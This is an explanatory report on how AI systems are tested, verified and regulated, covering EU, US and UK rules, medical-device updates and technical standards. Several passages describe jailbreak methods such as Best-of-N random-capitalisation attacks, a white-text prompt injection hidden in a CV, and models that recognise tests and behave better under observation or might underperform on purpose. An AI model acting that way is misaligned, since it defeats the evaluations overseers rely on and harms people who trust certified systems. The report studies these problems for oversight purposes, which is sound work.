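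A narrow guarantee can cover a large model if the proof doesn't depend on the model's internals. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence against attackers who add a string of odd tokens to a harmful request so that a safety filter misses it. The defence removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and runs the filter on every version. If the attacker added at most 20 tokens at the end, one version is the original request, so the attack fails if the filter recognises the original. This holds for any filter, but how often a filter recognises harmful requests must be tested, and the one in the study recognised only 92% of them. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who reword the request.

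In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) proved, for a simplified mathematical model of a language model, that if a behaviour has any chance of appearing, some prompt can make it likely. The theorem doesn't imply that such prompts are easy to find. Still, it suggests that training a model so that it rarely misbehaves is different from eliminating the misbehaviour.

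None of this comes close to proving that a chatbot on sale won't help a poisoner. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, told the prime minister in November 2026 that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026).

### What the laboratories do instead

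Laboratories test for particular dangers and publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Some tests measure capability. In one test reported in the Claude Opus 4 system card (May 2025), Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with the model scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 percentage points. Anthropic decided it could not rule out a serious risk and released the model with stricter safeguards.

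The result is hard to turn into a pass or fail. The graders marked a written plan, and assessors would have to judge how much a better plan raises the chance of an actual attack. A low score would also be weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because somebody with better prompts or tools might get more out of the same model.

Other testers try to provoke harmful output, which is called red-teaming. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, only about one in 30, but most agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

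Since nearly every system fails eventually, the effort needed to break one may be a better measure than whether it can be broken. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. For biological misuse, finding one took its experts about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. The safeguards had clearly improved, though seven hours is not long for a determined attacker.

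### The same question in other words

A model's test results can depend on how the questions are formatted. Levy and Perl cite experiments by Stanovsky and colleagues in which small changes to a prompt's format, with the same meaning, made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5–20%. China's rules for chatbots require a refusal rate of at least 95%. Switches in opposite directions may partly cancel out in the total, but a model could plausibly pass in one format and fail in another.

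Levy and Perl conclude that approval based on such tests can certify unsafe systems. The problem may be smaller than it seems for ordinary quiz questions. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 prompt templates on seven models and found that much of the variation in scores between templates came from rigid marking, such as a program failing to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form. The variation shrank substantially when a language model did the marking. This finding is less reassuring for tests of refusals, because an answer that explains how to make a poison is harmful regardless of how it is marked.

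Attackers can exploit the variation without skill. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that repeats a harmful request with random capitals and shuffled letters until the model complies. With up to 10,000 variants per request, it succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

By the 3/n formula, a thousand tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At a 0.3% failure rate, an attacker who tries a thousand independent variants has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A clean test run therefore gives little assurance against an attacker who makes as many attempts as the tester did.

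### Models that recognise a test

In 2015, American authorities found that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Language models can also recognise tests, without being programmed to.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both. Given one random example of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Later models are probably better at this, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to tell the two apart.

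A model that recognises a test may behave differently because of it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, suggests that this often happens. The team trained OpenAI's model o3 not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or hiding a mistake, and the rate of such actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Making the models more aware of being tested reduced covert actions, and making them less aware increased them. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness explains part of the improvement.

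Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) also reports this difficulty. In about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated tests, the model's output included a suspicion that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this suspicion, misbehaviour increased somewhat. This check is useful, but it depends on having found the right signals.

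Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share p of real cases, recognises a share r of the tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. The tester will measure a failure rate of

(1 − r) · p.

If the model recognises 80% of the tests and never misbehaves in those, the measured rate of misbehaviour is only a fifth of the true one. More tests of the same kind would reduce the margin of error but wouldn't correct this bias. Testers can copy real conversations to make their tests less recognisable, but few exist for a product that isn't on sale yet.

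### The European duties

The AI Act doesn't put general-purpose models through conformity assessment. There is no notified body, declaration of conformity or CE marking for them. Since August 2025, providers have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

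Providers of the most capable models have further duties because these models may pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful output. They must also reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce all these duties since August 2026.

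The details are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. A signatory must send the Commission a report on each model with systemic risk by the time of release, covering the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. But each company defines in advance how much risk it will accept, so two companies could both follow the Code and make opposite decisions about releasing equally dangerous models.

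Harmonised standards could eventually set common methods. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. The Commission presents the Code as a comparable tool, but only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. A provider that fully follows the Code may therefore still have to show that doing so was enough to comply.

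### Government testers

The United States and Britain have institutes that can test models more expertly than most regulators could. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission because anyone can download the company's models, but it depends on the developer for access to an unreleased model.

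Testing before release is voluntary in both countries. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing mandatory. The laboratories instead signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September.

A testing requirement can also be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier (most advanced) model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. The institute also asks why the framework relies on a new market of private assessors when there are only about five frontier laboratories, which a government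 team might test faster and more independently.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

Three proposals would go further. On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in the US Congress. Amodei published an outline for legislation on 30 November, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international "Manchester Compact" the same day.

| | Draft bill | Amodei's outline | Manchester Compact |
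|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Checks by registered evaluators, whom the laboratory may pay | Risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside the laboratories | Independent checks, details still to come |
| Threshold for blocking a model | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | "Unacceptable risk to the public" | None so far |
| Who decides | A federal court | The government, by a defined procedure | Not yet stated |

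Only the draft bill gives numbers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the danger must also be foreseeable and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. But nobody can measure such a risk the way they measure a braking distance. If an evaluator found that a model raises the score of a weapons plan from 25% to 63%, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court that this makes 50 deaths imminent, not just possible, even though any estimate of deaths from that test result would be guesswork.

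In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) raises other objections to the draft bill. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The draft would require the court to consider the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of leaving it on sale. The draft would also stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risks, and the Commerce Department could never set a standard for what counts as safe. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would license evaluators, though he credits Anthropic's draft with better rules on security and on models that escape control.

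Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part about state laws.

The November outline answers two of these objections. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the laboratories, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the testers would be government agencies or organisations they license, and the government could block a model's release or even its training. Companies would also have to assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally, so they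 would start producing evidence long before there is a product.

It sets no figure for "unacceptable". According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei would rather block models that reach a certain capability without matching safeguards than limit the computing power for research. Parekh calls the result close to a licence to train. Capability thresholds fit the danger better than a count of arithmetic operations, but they rely on tests, and a model that recognised those tests might do badly on purpose.

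David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that large laboratories can afford these fixed costs while makers of small custom models cannot, and calls the plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen (2026), who quote him in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, add that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. An earlier framework from Anthropic avoided most of this cost. Quartz (2026) reported in June that it covered only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. If a law kept those limits, Sacks's objection would be much weaker, but the advocates' worry would remain.

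More generally, Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

The Manchester Compact is so far a list of aims. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) names four "guardrails": AI does what people want and they can step in when it goes wrong, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves the public good. An assessor could test whether an operator can stop a particular system, but the government's own institute says nobody knows how to ensure that AI "does what we want". The institute is due to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these may settle what evidence would count.

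Much of the criticism is about the government's resolve. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported that Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for mandatory measures before release. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go. According to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026), the government now wants an international agreement before a British law, although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home.

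### Building on someone else's model

All three proposals address catastrophes, so they would do little for someone whose job application a chatbot has misread. The company that builds the product has to assess it for that kind of error. Under the AI Act, the maker of the CV-ranking program is the provider of a high-risk AI system and has to assess the whole system, even if it uses another company's language model.

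The model's provider must supply enough information for this. The Act's list includes the tasks the model is meant for, its architecture and size, the longest input it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data, but not the weights or any test results. For a high-risk product, the two companies must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the builder needs, but a small software firm has little bargaining power against a laboratory. The public system card may contain nothing about ranking CVs, even if it is more than a hundred pages long.

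Levy and Perl point out that without the weights, the builder can't prove anything about the network itself. A downloadable model would give the builder the weights, but current tools can't handle a network of that size.

Testing is more promising, because the builder has turned a general-purpose model into a product with one purpose. The builder can keep the wording of its prompt constant, which removes part of the variation, and run a few thousand real applications through the program several times each. It can also add a small, formally verified check that rejects any output other than a number from 0 to 100.

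But the model also reads the CVs, which the applicants write. An applicant may use white text on a white background to instruct the model to award full marks. The laboratory's tests may show how often its model obeys such hidden instructions in general, but only the builder can find out how often it does so in this program.

An employer can become a provider without writing any software. If it ranks applicants with a general chatbot that was not sold for recruitment, it has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one. Under Article 25 of the Act, the provider's duties then pass to the employer, who may know only what is on the model's website.

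## Does an assessment survive an update?

If a toaster maker changes the power cord, an engineer can say which tests the change affects. The EU's general guide to product rules lets the maker repeat only those tests, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Retraining a neural network can change every weight, and nobody can tell from the weights which answers will stay the same. A proof about the network covers only the exact weights it was made for, and a test result covers only the version tested.

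A conformity assessment and a formal verification can both lapse without retraining. For example, the maker may round the weights to fit the network onto a smaller chip, or a supplier may replace the language model inside a CV-ranking program.

Sometimes only the users change. Suppose that software finds 90% of melanomas and wrongly flags 20% of harmless moles. In a specialist clinic where 5% of the lesions are melanomas, it raises about four false alarms for every melanoma it finds. In a family doctor's practice where 1% are melanomas, it raises about 22. The software and its error rates are the same in both places, but a family doctor who relied on the clinic's test report would expect far too few false alarms for each melanoma found.

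### What counts as a new system

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Recital 128 of the Act gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. If another company makes the substantial modification, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

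In the European Commission's text, Article 43(4) adds an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Their changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical file. Providers therefore have a reason to foresee as many changes as possible. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. It is therefore unclear whether "we retrain every year on recent applications" would be enough.

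CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, considers a retailer that ranks job applicants with software it bought. If the retailer also uses the software to decide on promotions and adds a feature that judges applicants' videos, the change is probably substantial. Routine retraining on the last twelve months of applications is harder to classify, because accuracy may shift between groups of applicants. Lowering the shortlist cut-off in the settings, which changes who gets an interview without changing the code or the weights, is also hard to classify, as is a new language model from the supplier.

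For most high-risk uses, the provider makes this judgement alone. It decides whether its update is substantial and, if so, assesses itself again.

An update to one product can also harm another that hasn't changed. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate afterwards to set how easily its alarms go off. The maker of the first program recalibrates it on newer patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the second program now receives scores that mean something different from those it was validated with, so it may warn too late. Neither maker has clearly made a substantial modification.

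The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on these questions, which it was still preparing in June 2026.

### Changes approved in advance

The American FDA can approve changes to a medical device before the maker has made them. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

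- a description of each planned change, including whether it will reach all devices or only some, and whether software will install it automatically;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version, with pass marks set beforehand;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

If a change is in the plan and the new version passes, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. If the new version fails because of the change, the maker has to record the failure and keep the old version. Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness need a new submission. The plan can't change the device's intended use, and the FDA recommends listing only a limited number of specific changes.

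It also calls for makers to compare each new version with both the original and the previous one. Comparing only with the previous version would let small losses add up. If each version were allowed to be three percentage points worse than the last, the fifth update could be 15 points worse than the original even though every version had passed its test.

The FDA has authorised such plans through all three of its main routes, according to Healthcare Dive. One plan covers Fibresolve, software that examines chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If this information is missing, the software uses version 1.

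In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026), Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues ran both versions of the system on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, the system's maker.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 | 37 of 83 |
| Other patients whom it cleared | 188 of 217 | 191 of 217 |

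The protocol required the maker to rule out a loss of more than ten percentage points on either measure, and version 2 met this easily. The data don't establish that it is better, since the differences could be due to chance. The two versions gave different results for ten patients, and the totals imply that the update corrected eight of these results and made two wrong.

Testing both versions on the same patients isolates the effect of the new software. But those patients were enrolled between 2005 and 2018, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well either version works with today's patients and scanners. A fixed test set also becomes less reliable if the maker keeps trying new versions on it and picks the best.

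European medical device law does not yet provide for change plans. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, write that makers often sell devices whose AI never changes, because an update may trigger a new assessment. The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would introduce change plans, but only for changes that a maker can predict, and lawmakers are still negotiating it. Leaving a device unchanged also carries risk, because patients, scanners and medical practice change around it.

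### Updates for cars

Carmakers already send new software to cars over the air. UN Regulation No. 156, from 2020, requires them to have a management system for updates and to record which software versions belong to each approval. An authority audits the management system. Before every update, the carmaker checks whether it affects anything covered by the car's approval. A change to the map's colours does not, so the carmaker can send it out. If an update changes the approved behaviour of the brakes, the authority must first extend the approval or grant a new one. If an installation fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or at least reach a safe state.

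This works best where approval depends on exact tests. Under the new rules for self-driving cars, approval depends largely on a safety case, and almost any change to the driving software could affect part of that case. The UN's working group put "system updates and thresholds" on its list of future work in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the United States, where carmakers certify their own cars, no authority has to approve an update.

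| Rules | Changes allowed without a new assessment | Changes that need one |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Those planned in the first assessment, and those that affect neither compliance nor purpose | Unplanned changes that affect either |
| FDA, with a change plan | Those in the plan that pass its tests, and minor ones | Others that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Those that don't affect the car's approval | Those that do |

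The FDA and the AI Act both let a maker replace the most important part of a product, its trained model, after a single assessment. The FDA reviews the maker's plan for such changes first, while the AI Act doesn't require anyone outside the company to review it for most high-risk uses.

### Carrying a proof over to new weights

A maker who has proved something about a network can reuse some of that work after retraining. Branch-and-bound tools split a proof into cases and spend much of their time finding useful splits. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a method that starts the new proof from the old cases, after removing splits that didn't help much. The new network must have the same layers and units as the old one.

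A proof that reuses the old cases is as reliable as a fresh one. A unit is either on or off whatever its weights are, so the old cases still cover every input, and the tool recalculates the bounds for each case with the new weights. A bad split only makes the proof take longer.

In experiments, this made verification 2.4 times as fast on average for networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu networks. The speedup helps a maker who has 10,000 claims to recheck after every update, but it doesn't make it feasible to verify much larger networks. In the worst case, each additional undecided unit doubles the work, so a verifier that is 3.8 times as fast can handle about two more units in the same time.

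Some updates need no new proof at all. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes a method that allows each weight a range of values and proves the claim for the whole range. The two-unit network from the proof by hand shows how this works. Its six weights are all 1 or −1, its output never exceeds 1, and the claim allows up to 1.5. If every weight may move by 0.1 in either direction, the output can reach at most

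1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21,

so the claim survives any retraining that stays within these ranges. It also survives changes of 0.22, but not of 0.23, because 1.23 × 1.23 is about 1.51. In a network with many layers, the ranges multiply many more times, so the permitted changes are presumably much smaller. If the maker retrains only the last layer, the tool can keep its results for all the earlier layers.

Other ways to speed up verification don't carry over to new weights. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that stores combinations of unit states that a solver has ruled out and reuses them for related claims about the same network. After retraining, a combination that was impossible may become possible.

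The easiest proofs to keep are those that don't depend on the weights, such as the proof about a guard. That proof stays valid after every update to the network, and the maker only has to retest how often the guard intervenes.

### Testing and watching the new version

In regression testing, programmers rerun all their old tests on each new version to catch anything that used to work and no longer does. For a trained network, the total score is not enough, because an update can correct eight results and spoil two, and the score will still rise. The maker should also examine the spoiled results, which may all come from the same brand of scanner.

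A staged release limits the damage from faults that these tests miss. Suppose a product handles 100,000 cases a day and the maker sends 3% of them to the new version. If the new version has a fault that affects one case in 1,000, the fault has a 95% chance of occurring on the first day. It would affect about three cases that day, compared with about 100 in a full release. The staged release helps only if somebody notices the fault and the maker can switch back.

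European law makes such trials harder to plan. The AI Act exempts research and testing before sale, but not tests in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a separate, regulated route for those. CERRE warns that it is unclear how these rules apply to the common practice of sending some users' requests to an unreleased version.

After release, makers watch for drift, a gradual change in the inputs or in what they mean. A program can easily detect changes in the inputs by comparing the brightness of today's photographs, the patients' ages or the share of flagged lesions with the figures from the original tests. But checking whether accuracy has fallen requires the correct diagnoses. Doctors rarely remove a mole that the software classifies as harmless, so a missed melanoma may go undiscovered for years.

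The FDA accepts drift as a trigger for retraining under a change plan. It also asks makers how they will detect worse performance in particular patient groups, and whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version.

### A skin-lesion classifier with new training images

Suppose a manufacturer sells software that analyzes photographs of skin lesions for family doctors. The software performs poorly on dark skin, so the manufacturer collects new photographs, many of them of dark skin, and retrains the network. The design, the camera and the intended use stay the same.

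| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Proof that no picture file can crash the program | Carries over if the compiled code is the same |
| Tests of the camera | Carry over |
| Audit of the company's development process | Mostly carries over, but the retraining needs its own records |
| Proofs of local robustness | The maker must repeat them and can reuse the old splits |
| Accuracy tests, overall and by skin type | The maker must repeat them |
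| Study of doctors using the software | Depends on how much the answers change |

If the new version flags about as many lesions as before and makes similar mistakes, doctors will probably use it in the same way. If it flags twice as many, they may start to ignore it, and the maker should repeat the study.

The old accuracy test is also too small for the group that matters most here. If it contains 20 melanomas on dark skin and the new version finds all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. The maker therefore has to reserve some of the new photographs for testing, even though the network would probably learn more from training on all of them.

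The probabilities the software reports need a separate check. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* found that such probabilities drifted when the patient group changed, and that a simple local correction was unreliable.

In the United States, the maker would first check its change plan. The FDA gives a hypothetical example of a nearly identical product, whose plan covers only additional phones and tablets with cameras that meet a minimum standard. Under that plan, retraining for better accuracy on dark skin would probably need a new submission, as would adding a thermal camera or selling a version to patients. If the plan had included the retraining, with a pass mark for each skin type, the maker could test the new version and, if it passed, release it without a new submission.

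In the EU, this kind of software usually needs assessment by a notified body. The maker first judges whether the change is significant, but device law relies mainly on the notified body to oversee such changes. From August 2028, the AI Act's rule on substantial modifications is also due to apply. The maker could plan the retraining in advance to satisfy that rule, but the same update may still need a new assessment under device law unless the reform of that law passes.

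## What do product standards require, and who writes them?

European law requires toys for children under three to be too big to swallow or inhale. The standard EN 71-1 specifies a test for this, using a cylinder 31.7 millimetres wide that resembles a young child's throat. If the toy or any part that comes off it fits entirely inside the cylinder, the toy fails.

The AI Act's requirement for "appropriate" accuracy needs similar treatment. A standard can define accuracy, prescribe how to measure it and set a minimum. China's technical rules for chatbots set a minimum of 90% acceptable answers, but international and European standards for AI mostly provide only definitions and measurement methods.

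A definition alone can decide how good a product looks. Suppose a detector has to draw a box around each pedestrian in a picture. Testers usually compare its box with the correct one by dividing the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover. If both boxes are one unit wide and two units high, and the detector's box is 0.3 units too far to the right, the overlap is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and the total area is 2 + 2 − 1.4 = 2.6. The ratio is

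1.4 / 2.6 ≈ 0.54.

A tester who requires a ratio of at least 0.5 counts this pedestrian as detected, while one who requires at least 0.75 counts a miss. Researchers use both thresholds, so two testers could honestly report very different accuracy figures for the same detector.

In a standard, "shall" introduces a requirement and "should" introduces a recommendation. If a standard says that makers *should* report results for children separately, a maker who doesn't can still claim to follow the standard.

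Harmonised standards are voluntary, but once a standard's reference is published in the EU's Official Journal, a maker who follows it gets a presumption of conformity. A maker who takes another approach has to convince the authorities without that presumption. Tretow (2026), in a German law journal, says that publication gives these standards "faktische Geltungskraft", roughly "force in practice".

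### Standards for the company

The standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes a management system for organisations that make or use AI. The organisation sets goals, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records, audits itself and corrects problems. An independent body can certify the system, as one did for Anthropic in January 2025. The organisation decides which of its activities the system covers, and it may leave out any of the standard's 38 suggested controls if it gives a reason.

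An auditor who visits the maker of the CV-ranking program would ask whether the company has set an accuracy target, measured the program against it and acted on the results. The company chooses the target, so one maker might aim to find 95% of qualified applicants and another 60%, and both could earn the same certificate. The auditor also examines only a sample of the company's work, which may not include the program that a particular buyer wants.

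The certificate still has some value, because a company that records and investigates complaints will probably notice sooner if its program rejects good nurses. But the certificate is evidence about how the company works, so a buyer who wants to know how the program ranks nurses needs test results.

EN 18286 is also a standard for the company, but its goals come from the law. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system that includes procedures for testing, handling data, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. EN 18286 sets out how to build one. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't cover everything in Article 17, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

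CEN and CENELEC nevertheless asked their members in late 2025 about adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard. An "EN" prefix therefore doesn't show that a standard gives a presumption of conformity, and a maker has to check the Official Journal for that.

EN 18286 is a standard on quality management. It applies to every sector, so it can hardly set an error rate for any of them, and a well-run company can still sell a poor product. Two CEN-CENELEC publications therefore claim too much for it. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says, "This standard changes everything", and *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says consumers can expect "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI".

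### Standards for the neural network

ISO/IEC 24029-2, the 2023 standard on formal methods for neural networks, is much closer to the product. Its user first defines a domain, the set of inputs that a claim covers, and then chooses what to prove about it. The standard describes four kinds of property:

- Stability: the answer stays the same throughout the domain. Local robustness is the case where the domain surrounds a single input.
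- Sensitivity: the output changes only so much when the input changes. For example, one more year of experience might move an applicant's score by at most five points.
- Relevance: the inputs that influence the output most are the ones that should. A recruiter would want experience to count for more than the applicant's postcode.
- Reachability: a machine that the network steers never enters a forbidden state, such as a drone leaving its corridor.

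The standard also explains which types of tools suit which networks, and where proofs fit into a product's life. During design, developers can examine which input features the network responds to and whether it separates the classes clearly. Before release, they try to prove the properties for parts of the domain and measure how much disturbance the network withstands. Once the product is in use, they check whether it still operates within the domain they analysed.

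The standard doesn't specify how large a disturbance the network must withstand, or for what share of the test pictures the maker must have a proof. In the competition results described earlier, one photo classifier design had a certified accuracy of 66% for changes of two brightness steps and 35.5% for eight. A maker could report either figure and correctly claim to have followed the standard, so a buyer learns little from that claim without the numbers.

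Many networks are too large for such proofs. ISO and IEC have been preparing a third part of the standard, on statistical methods, and ETUC reported that the draft was out for a vote in December 2025. An assessor will have to check which part a result falls under, because a part 2 result can hold for every input in the domain, while a part 3 result would be an estimate.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Carmakers already had ISO 26262 for faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error, and ISO 21448 for hazards from parts that work as designed. ISO/PAS 8800 adds steps for trained components. The maker starts from a safety requirement for the whole car, works out what the network must contribute to meeting it, and then works out what the data must contain. If the network has to detect children at dusk, the training and test data must include enough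 examples of them. Finally, the maker has to argue from the evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, much as in a safety case.

This standard doesn't set an error rate either. It is also provisional. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", needs less agreement than a full international standard, and ISO must convert it into another kind of document or withdraw it within six years. Aviation's counterpart, ED-324, is still a draft.

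### Europe's missing standards

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. After that deadline passed, the Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which also passed, according to the European Parliament.

CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, the first standard in the request to be ready, in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology rules, reports that EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published a reference to it in the Official Journal. A week later, all the other standards in the request were still in development.

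The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that a standard covers, as the European Commission states in its request. The maker of the CV-ranking program can therefore rely on EN 18286 for its quality management system, but not for the program's accuracy, training data or human oversight. The gap matters more to makers of biometric systems, who cannot assess their own conformity unless they have harmonised standards or equivalent specifications to follow.

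In December 2025, ETUC described the main drafts as follows:

| Subject | What the draft is about | Stage in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | A general framework for all AI systems | Public comment planned for February 2026 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | How to measure the quality of results, and how to choose and interpret the measures | Working draft |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | A general framework for all AI systems | Public comment planned for January 2026 |
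| Risk management | How to find, judge and reduce risks | Review of over 400 requests to reconsider the text |
| Data sets | How to collect and prepare data, and how to measure whether they are representative, complete and correct | Working draft expected soon |
| Bias | Concepts, measures and requirements for finding and treating bias | Working draft expected soon |
| Cybersecurity | Technical requirements for protecting AI systems | Complete redraft after a review by the Commission |

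The committee had collected material for a catalogue of risks but left it out of the risk management draft to finish sooner. It planned to return to the catalogue in 2026. A provider working from the first version may therefore learn how to judge a risk without getting a list of risks to look for.

The description of the draft standard on bias includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The deployer is whoever uses the system, such as an employer. If the final standard covered only this kind of bias, the two companies could decide without the applicants which of the two exact meanings of fairness to measure.

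CEN and CENELEC wanted to finish the standards by the end of 2026, but several may not be ready until April 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* (January 2026). Makers would then have about eight months to read the standards, run the tests and change any products that do badly before the first duties start in December 2027.

The Commission can write common specifications when standards are late, don't fit the request or don't adequately address fundamental rights. These specifications also give a presumption of conformity, and a provider who departs from them has to show that its own solution is at least as good. If a standard is late because the subject is technically complex, the Commission should consider that before writing specifications, according to a recital in the Act (reproduced by Springlex, 2024).

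CADE reports that the Commission was planning non-binding guidelines as a substitute. These would help a maker understand what "appropriate" might mean, but would not give it a presumption of conformity.

### Who sits on the committee

The members of JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, write the standards. Most experts join through a national standards body, such as Germany's DIN. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. ETUC represented trade unions at the meeting. It lists ANEC, for consumers, and SBS, for small businesses, among the participants, along with several non-profit groups, including Equinet, an association of equality bodies, and the children's rights organisation 5Rights.

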